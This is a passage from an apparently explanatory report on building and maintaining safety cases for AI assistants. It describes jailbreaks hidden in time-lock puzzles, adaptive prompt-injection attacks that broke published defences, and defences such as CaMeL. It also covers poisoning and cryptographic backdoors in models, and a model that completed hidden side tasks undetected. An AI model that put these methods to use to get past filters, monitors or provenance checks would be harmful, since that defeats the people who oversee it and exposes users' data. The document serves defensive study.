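Anyone who does not know $p$ and $q$ apparently has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times, and cannot save time by using more computers. The attacker knows both primes, so they can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. In a toy example with $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent 1,024 reduces to 4, so the solution is $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can find them from their product $n$.

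The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random data.
2. The attacker uses this data in place of random choices when generating an innocent-looking prompt, so that it determines the wording.
3. The model works backwards from the wording to the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

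A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also requires that the filter run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals, and that innocent prompts vary enough for the wording to hide the data. The model must be one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose, which looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them.

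A second theorem covers filters on answers, even filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer depends on something neither the model nor the filter can check. It therefore applies more to subtle harms, such as a flaw in a long business plan, than to obvious ones.

Theorems by Ball and colleagues show that no fast external filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI systems safe. The company's assistant almost certainly does not solve time-lock puzzles that strangers send it. But real models have a milder form of the problem when they can interpret a request that their filter cannot. Examples include the Base64 requests that models answered in 2023 and the scattered requests that Cunningham and colleagues found. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the specific filter and model used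 together. One of the theorems' assumptions does not hold for Anthropic's probe, because it reads the model's internals, but this does not prove that the probe works.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

A filter reduces the chance that an attack will succeed. The company can also reduce the harm that a successful attack could do, by giving the assistant fewer powers. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the surrounding software permits and $h(c)$ the harm that action $c$ could cause. Whatever an attacker writes, no single action can cause more harm than

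$$\max_{c \in P}\, h(c).$$

Like the list of approved addresses, this bound still holds against a new kind of prompt injection. But useful actions are often harmful in the wrong circumstances. If the assistant is allowed to send e-mail at all, an attacker may be able to use that permission to send out the contracts.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows or blocks an action depending on where the data it uses came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A quarantined model processes the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, records the origin of each piece of data, and checks every action against a set of rules before taking it.

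Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the total on a supplier's invoice and send it to the accounts department. The privileged model plans to open the invoice, extract the total and send it to accounts. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward last quarter's contracts, the quarantined model may follow it, but it cannot add a step to the plan. If the employee had instead asked for a reply to the address printed on the invoice, the attacker could have chosen that address. The program would record that the address came from a stranger, and a rule could stop it from sending anything confidential there.

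CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents that use tools, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers it well suited to companies that cannot retrain their models, because it works without access to the model's internals. The paper also points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

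The protection depends on how good the rules are, and it does not ensure that the extracted information is true. The invoice could still state a false total, which the assistant would send to accounts. The design also does not suit some requests. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever an e-mail asks, the sender determines the plan.

The company could also require a person to confirm each risky action. The confirmation screen should take the recipient and attachments directly from the mail program, because an attacker who controls the assistant could also control its description of the message. Frequent requests cause the same problem as the warning buzzer in the train cab. If the assistant sends 200 messages a day and one in 10,000 results from an attack, staff will approve harmless messages for about 50 days between attacks. Asking only about new recipients or confidential attachments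 would keep requests rare enough for staff to read them.

### Enforcing the assumption or guessing

Some guards make it true again that inputs are benign, while others block only the inputs that appear hostile. For example, the company could let the assistant read only e-mail with a valid digital signature from a colleague. The assistant would then receive documents from the same people as in the 10,000 tests, so the old argument that documents in use will resemble the tested ones would apply again. A filter that lets strangers' mail through unless it looks suspicious does not restore that argument.

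The difference shows in the failure rate. Let $q$ again be the failure rate on ordinary documents and $a$ the hostile share. If a filter misses a share $m$ of hostile documents, and $s$ is the success rate of those it misses, the earlier formula for the overall failure rate becomes

$$(1-a)\,q + a\,m\,s.$$

With $a = 1\%$, $m = 10\%$ and $s = 2\%$, attacks add only 0.002 percentage points. But $m$ is an average over the attacks in a test, and an attacker who reuses one message that passes the filter pushes it towards 100%. Researchers have also broken many published detectors by designing attacks specifically for them. A signature check does not depend on what the message says, so better wording does not help the attacker, who must instead steal a key, take over a colleague's account or find a fault in the checking software. These are familiar security problems that the company can assign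 somebody to manage.

Authentication shows who sent a message, but not who wrote everything in it. A colleague who forwards a supplier's e-mail also signs the supplier's text, including any hidden instructions. The company would have to remove forwarded text and attachments that came from outside, or track their origin as CaMeL does. A dishonest colleague would also pass the check. The old tests assumed that colleagues were honest, and signatures let the company rely on that assumption again but don't make it any safer.

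The main drawback of strict authentication is that it shuts out strangers, and the company connected the assistant to outside e-mail to deal with them. The company could let the assistant act on signed internal mail and keep it limited to summarizing mail from strangers. If the company also wants the assistant to act on some strangers' requests, such as changing a delivery date, it will need a filter or a person to check those requests, and will have to find out how well that check stops someone who is trying to get past it.

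## Testing a repaired system and turning the result into a claim

An owner who has retrained a model or put a guard around it needs to know how well the repair works against someone trying to defeat it. The easiest test is to run a fixed test set, a list of known attacks that stay the same whatever the defence, and count how many succeed. Another is to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The tests of Gemini 2.5 showed that the two methods can give very different results for the same model.

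An owner can easily repeat fixed tests after every update to check that old weaknesses have not returned. But these tests give little information about new attacks, because a real attacker whose message fails will change it and try again.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

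Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Three train the model on attacks, and four add a separate filter model. The last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to the untrusted material.

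All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some messages, scores them by how the system responds, keeps the most promising, and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which words to change. The team found these unreliable for text and used them against only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and learns from the scores. The team gave it the part of each paper that explains how the defence works.
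- In automated search, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The table gives results from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is an automated search. All rows except the last use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

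| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
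| MELON | Secret | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign (a separate model) | Training | 73% | 5% | 96% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, so a buyer who relied on that figure would have been badly misled. The other two training defences did no better, as reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to the developers training the models on attacks prepared in advance instead of attacks found during training.

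The attacks also took few queries. Against the two prompt defences in the table, the search typically needed 14 to find its first success, compared with 13 when there was no defence. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

Keeping a design secret helped a little. With another base model, Llama 3.3, search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the paper and the code.

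GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. Without a defence, the fixed attack never worked on it, and adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. With Spotlighting, adaptive search succeeded 47% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have raised these figures. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have measured 0% with and without Spotlighting, and so could not have told whether it worked.

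### People and automated search

People and automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The group's advantage probably came more from the number of people and the variety of their ideas than from the skill of a typical member.

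The participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They could learn only from its responses, so an attacker who knew the design might do better still.

Success rates per attempt give a very different impression of the same competition. In one challenge combining GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. That figure describes the typical submission, and many submissions came from inexperienced people. The owner of a widely used model should pay more attention to the group's result, because one person can publish a successful attack for others to copy.

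### What failed attacks establish

Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the attacks that the testers tried, $S$ the set of all messages an attacker could send, and $p(x)$ the probability that message $x$ works. Then

$$\max_{1 \le i \le k} p(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} p(x).$$

The test measures how often the attacks tried succeed, but the owner needs to know how often the best possible attack would succeed. One reliable attack is enough to show that a defence is broken. If every attack tried fails, an untried one could still succeed every time. Nasr and colleagues therefore write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

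A failed attack is some evidence that the defence works if the testers were capable of succeeding. The owner should record what the testers knew, how long they tried, and how many queries they made. Giving the same testers an undefended version also helps, because if they cannot break that either, their failure against the defended version is little evidence that the defence works.

The grading needs checking too. In an attack on StruQ, one of the training defences, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show that it could control the answer. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

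The attacks were not tested against CaMeL and similar designs, where they would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. A fair test would use tasks where the assistant's plan has to depend on what it reads. Among training-based defences, SecPO has since resisted adaptive attacks much better than MetaSecAlign.

### Attack rates in recent system cards

Developers publish their own test results in a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's cards now give prompt injection success rates by number of attempts, and these rates have fallen quickly. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. In computer-use tests, the single-attempt success rate fell from 17.8% to 0.43%. In browser tests, the share of environments that attackers breached fell from 80.41% to 0.68%.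 On a general test of indirect prompt injection, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100, or 6.1% when the model used extended thinking.

Safeguards around the model made less difference. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

Gray Swan's benchmark lets readers compare developers. The table adds more models to the results for Claude Opus 5 (2.0% within 15 attempts) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%).

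| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Schneier |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | Schneier |

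OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, but the model did almost exactly as well on this test as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic published the comparison and had an interest in the result, although an outside firm built the benchmark. The result is still a good reason to test a retrained model with attackers that were not used in its training.

Fifteen is also a small number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues' search typically took 58 queries when it succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so stopping at 15 would have missed more than half of its successes.

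The improvement continued after Opus 5. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. A model that resists prompt injection may still comply with a user's malicious requests. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, did well on prompt injection, but in agent tests without the usual safeguards it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic compared.

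Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. If he is right, a safety case can't claim that no attack works and has to make a weaker claim.

### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show one way to turn test results into a claim. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer claims only that its safeguards keep the expected harm from releasing the assistant below a stated threshold, because breaking them takes more time than most people will spend.

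The developer first estimates that time. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm. Testers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work. Some safeguards need a separate test. For example, banning testers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the developer instead adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account, as estimated by another group of testers.

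The result is a curve $E(r)$, the time needed to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. Its shape matters as much as its height, because a safeguard that looks strong for a few requests may give little protection against someone who needs many. Suppose one tester needs 10 hours for every request, and another needs 60 hours to find a method that then works on each further request in six minutes. After five requests, the first has spent 50 hours and the second about 60. After 50 requests, the first has spent 500 hours and the second about 65.

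The developer then uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much the assistant adds to the existing risk. Let $a$ be the number of serious attempts to cause the harm each year, $D$ the expected damage if one succeeds, and $f(t)$ the distribution of how long people persist. Let $p_A(t)$ be the chance of success after time $t$ in situation $A$, where the assistant may be absent, unguarded or guarded. The annual risk is

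$$R(A) = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

and the guarded assistant adds $R(\text{guarded}) - R(\text{absent})$. To find $p_{\text{guarded}}$, the developer shifts the curve for the unguarded assistant. If a person makes $Q$ requests a day without safeguards, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days, and with safeguards they take $E(r)$ longer:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

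In this made-up example, the safeguards double the time every task takes, so someone who works for three months with the guarded assistant gets as far as someone who works for six weeks with the unguarded one.

| Time before giving up | Share of people | Chance of success: no assistant | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
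| 6 months | 5% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.35% | 2.30% | 0.60% |

With 100 attempts a year, the unguarded assistant would add 1.95 successful attempts and the guarded one 0.25, so the safeguards would remove about 87% of the added risk. But nobody can measure how long such people persist. If 10% rather than 5% kept going for six months, and 75% gave up after one month, the guarded assistant would add 0.35 successes, which is 40% more. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when a conclusion depends on its details.

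### The premises of the argument

The safety case needs all of the following to be true:

1. The only way the assistant could add more risk than the threshold allows is by helping novices along the pathway that the developer has studied.
2. The test requests represent what those novices would ask.
3. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
4. The testers are more capable on average than the novices, have at least the same resources, and have good reason to try hard.
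5. The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
6. The developer has not overestimated how much time account bans cost an attacker.
7. The uplift model does not underestimate the current risk, or the risk if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
8. The developer notices rising risk and corrects it within a set period, which the example puts at one month.
9. The safeguards stay in place and remain effective.

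Most of the evidence for these premises is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues admit that some assumptions of the uplift model are false, such as that attempts are spread evenly over the year, but they argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. An overly cautious model could repeatedly raise false alarms, which would burden companies and might lead them to ignore it.

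The fourth premise depends on how the developer treats its testers. The developer pays them for success, gives them no shares in the company, and tells them at least as much about the safeguards as attackers could learn. Testers may also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them. This partly addresses the difference between individuals and groups in the 2025 competition, because a novice who could never find an attack might still download one.

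The fifth premise has become harder to support since 2025. One of Clymer and colleagues' two arguments for it was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it treated as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that it could serve by helping novices cause this kind of harm, and this argument does not depend on the model's abilities.

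### Repair as part of the argument

Traditional safety cases mostly describe a system at the time of approval. Here, the developer also relies on its own later actions. It keeps testing after release, pays rewards for jailbreaks, and retrains the model and its filters on new ones every 24 hours. If the estimated risk still rises towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

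Whether a month is short enough depends on how quickly harm could follow. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which somebody releases a jailbreak that works on every request. People who are partway through an attempt then progress as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. With the example's parameters, the annual risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. In general, the argument needs

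$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

The condition is much harder to meet if a few successful requests can cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The office assistant is one of them, because a single successful message could make it send out last quarter's contracts within seconds.

Safety engineers call an argument kept up to date in this way a "dynamic safety case". Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015, using monitoring data to revise the argument throughout a system's life, and illustrated it with an example from aviation. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to advanced AI, with measured indicators that show when parts of an argument need revision. Clymer and colleagues contribute a specific quantity to monitor, the time testers need to get past the safeguards, and a way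 to translate changes in that time into changes in risk.

In summer 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a jailbreak had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the company had largely fixed a known vulnerability, but it does not show how long a skilled tester would need to find another, which the safety case would need to establish.

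### The outages of November 2026

The argument also assumes that repairs do not cause serious harm themselves. Events in November 2026 give some reason to doubt this. AI had recently helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, which led to urgent calls for updates. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, explained that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patching, and that this had happened at the agency.

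The agency said only that the network was offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts may be true, but they don't establish how much the urgency contributed.

Other outages that month affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the FAA. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, so it would be wrong to blame them all on security patches. The Microsoft outage is still relevant to repair because the company traced it partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing during the summer. A day of testing before release would probably not have revealed a fault that took months to appear.

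More such outages are likely. In a later interview, summarised in Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026), Clayton told Americans to expect them as organisations modernise old systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials also warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

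Waiting to install a patch is also dangerous, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers use AI to do this. Owners who have not yet installed the patch are then easier to attack.

An AI developer that runs its own filters has some advantages over the owner of an old computer network. It can update every user's filter at once without giving attackers the new code, test the update on stored requests, and switch back to the old version if something goes wrong. *What the hell is going on?* (Geller, 2026) describes the harder problem facing businesses whose ageing systems were not designed for current threats.

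Daily updates create many chances for a mistake. If one update in 1,000 causes a serious failure, and failures are independent, a developer that updates every day has about a 31% chance of at least one in a year. For example, an AI filter might suddenly block many harmless requests or stop blocking an old jailbreak. A safety case that relies on daily repair therefore needs evidence about the repairs, such as how many past updates the developer had to reverse.

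The owner also has to decide how long to test each one. Suppose an outage would cost $c$, attacks cause expected harm of $h$ a day while the hole is open, and $d$ days of testing reduce the chance of an outage from $\varepsilon_0$ to $\varepsilon_d$. The testing is worthwhile if

$$(\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_d)\,c > h\,d.$$

If an outage would cost $1 million and one day of testing reduces its probability from 1% to 0.2%, the test saves an expected $8,000. The owner should wait a day if attacks would cause less than $8,000 of harm in that time. Restricting the system during the test lowers $h$, so waiting is justified in more cases.

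### A claim for the office assistant

Suppose the company has put a filter in front of its assistant. It hires ten people, explains the filter to them, and gives each 40 hours to attack the system through e-mails from outside the company. They try to make the assistant send a confidential file to a stranger, and to make it mislead a user about a message. Nobody gets it to send the file, but four get it to mislead a user, the fastest after 12 hours.

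The company should not conclude that the assistant will never send out a confidential file. In 400 hours, the testers tried only the attacks they thought of, and any repair would come too late once a file had been sent. To support this claim, the company is better off relying on the list of approved addresses.

The result for misleading summaries is more useful because a false summary does less damage, and staff may discover it before anyone acts on it. The company could claim that outsiders who know the design need at least several hours of skilled work to mislead a user, provided it names the model and filter versions, describes the testers, and gives the date. It could also commit to repeating the test every month and to limiting the assistant to internal mail if any tester succeeds within, say, four hours. The claim would lapse as soon as the supplier changed the model or somebody published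 an attack that others could copy in minutes.

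## Attacks that may have happened before anyone looked for them

Testers can learn how the office assistant responds to hostile e-mails by sending it some, but this is unlikely to reveal whether somebody tampered with the model before the company bought it or altered the results of its 10,000 tests. To check for this, the company needs the system's provenance, the record of where its data, code, weights and test results came from and who could alter them.

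Provenance is the hardest part of a safety case to add later. If the assistant is bad at resisting hostile e-mails, the company can retrain it or add a filter, and the improvement counts from that day on. But if nobody recorded who could edit the training data in 2024, the company can only reconstruct that record from people's memories and old backups, and an attacker who had access at the time could have altered the backups too.

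The same limit applies to checking files with a cryptographic hash. Suppose the company stores the hash $H(w_{t_0})$ of the model's weights at time $t_0$, and at a later time $t_1$ finds that

$$H(w_{t_1}) = H(w_{t_0}).$$

The weights are then the same as they were at $t_0$. The match is no evidence about anything that happened before $t_0$.

The 2013 device case includes a supply-chain claim that the delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one. Supporting that claim requires this kind of record. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use a development tool to insert malicious code or to hide problems the tool finds.

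### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to change what it learns. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned training samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical for large models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.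 Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it did not work. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the poisoned share of the largest models' training data was only

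$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

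Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor that makes an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and kept all the later training clean. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

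That attack used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, far more than the 2025 one, though it sometimes worked with about 500,000. Larger models are not always more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a general preference for one answer over another, with no trigger. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. All these models are small by commercial standards, so it is uncertain how well either kind of poisoning would survive in the model behind the office assistant.

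### A backdoor that testing cannot find

A supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, can build a backdoor into the model itself as well as plant documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can use its own data to check the classifier's accuracy. But the supplier could have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

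Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Treat each application as a message $m$ followed by some minor details $\sigma$. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde{h}(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

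Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant this kind of backdoor in any classifier, and that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ differ. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If, say, one in $2^{128}$ possible values of $\sigma$ is valid, a random test triggers the backdoor with probability about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so running 10 trillion tests instead of 10,000 would make no practical difference.

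An expert who examined the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. A second theorem rules this out for certain simple networks, even if the expert also has the training data. One of them classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i} w_i \cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$, but the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers that stay fixed. The attacker picks a secret key $k$ and chooses each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. Telling these $g_i$ from honest random numbers would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

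The attacker in this construction uses the right training method on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. A record of the data and code would therefore not reveal the attack unless it also showed where the random numbers came from.

The second theorem does not cover language models, whose training adjusts all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. But they show that an attacker can build a network with a signature backdoor so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, does not change it at all. An owner therefore cannot count on fine-tuning to remove every backdoor.

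Poisoning gives an attacker less power than this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who affect a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. But the defender has to get the examples first, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

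### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors that nobody has detected. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, pick a random number, such as 57, and use the program three times:

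1. Add 57 to 20, which gives 77.
2. Subtract 57 from 30, which gives 73 modulo 100.
3. Add the two results, which gives 150, or 50 modulo 100.

Each step fails at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong when given that sum directly.

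Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear formula. To answer a suspicious input, they query the model at random points on a line through that input and extrapolate. The attacker cannot predict the points, and a model that passed an accuracy test must be correct on most inputs. They have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

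The security guarantee holds only if the true answers have the assumed form, whether or not the supplier is honest. Nobody knows a formula of this kind for a good e-mail summary, so the company cannot use the method on its assistant. An owner with trustworthy data can always train a new model from scratch, so removal is worthwhile only when it is cheaper.

### The argument for rebuilding

These results suggest an argument that some systems are beyond repair:

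1. The approval relied on training and evidence that nobody had tampered with.
2. Nobody protected the training and evidence or recorded who could alter them.
3. Testing cannot stand in for the missing record.
4. The owner therefore cannot restore the original claim and must rebuild the system.

The first premise is true of claims about how the model behaves, but a safety case usually contains other claims. For example, the file server limits which files the assistant can open even if the model has a backdoor, although the company should also check where the server's software came from.

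The second premise is often only partly true, since a supplier may have kept signed copies of some versions or logs of who had access. Records of training data tend to be poor, though. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that widely used collections have missing or ambiguous information about their sources. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could verify nearly every property of a training run by repeating parts of it, but only if the developer had kept the full transcript.

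Statistical checks on the finished model cannot replace a transcript. They can show that a model learned from the data its developer declared, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that this does not rule out undeclared additions. They propose that software make a signed record during training, with fingerprints of the data and weights at each step. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. That overhead is modest for new models, but the method cannot be applied to models that have already been trained.

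The third premise depends on the attacker. It follows from the theorems, under their assumptions, if the supplier uses the 2022 constructions. Searching sometimes works against cruder backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what an auditor could find with the weights but without the training data or a clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for effective prompts never recovered the trigger. Trying a long list of candidates one by one recovered it when the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An auditor could try all 100,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary, but not all $10^{25}$ possible five-token phrases.

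Attackers can also adapt to a detector, as they do to other defences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that finds part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights alone. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in the test, but on none of the 16 where the attacker had adapted to it. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean, as with other attack tests.

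The conclusion is only partly right. If the first three premises hold, the owner cannot restore the claim that nobody tampered with the old model. But a rebuilt model may have the same problem. If the supplier trains it on the same web pages, it will learn from the same 250 poisoned documents. Even a perfect record of the training data would list those documents without showing that they were poisoned. If somebody later identifies a poisoned page, though, the supplier can use the record to find which models learned from it.

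### Alternatives to a complete rebuild

If the supplier has a trustworthy copy of an earlier version, it can start again from that copy. Suppose the supplier signed the base model in January, and a contractor fine-tuned it in March on data that nobody kept. Repeating the fine-tuning from the January copy on new, recorded data removes anything the contractor planted, but not anything planted before the base model was signed.

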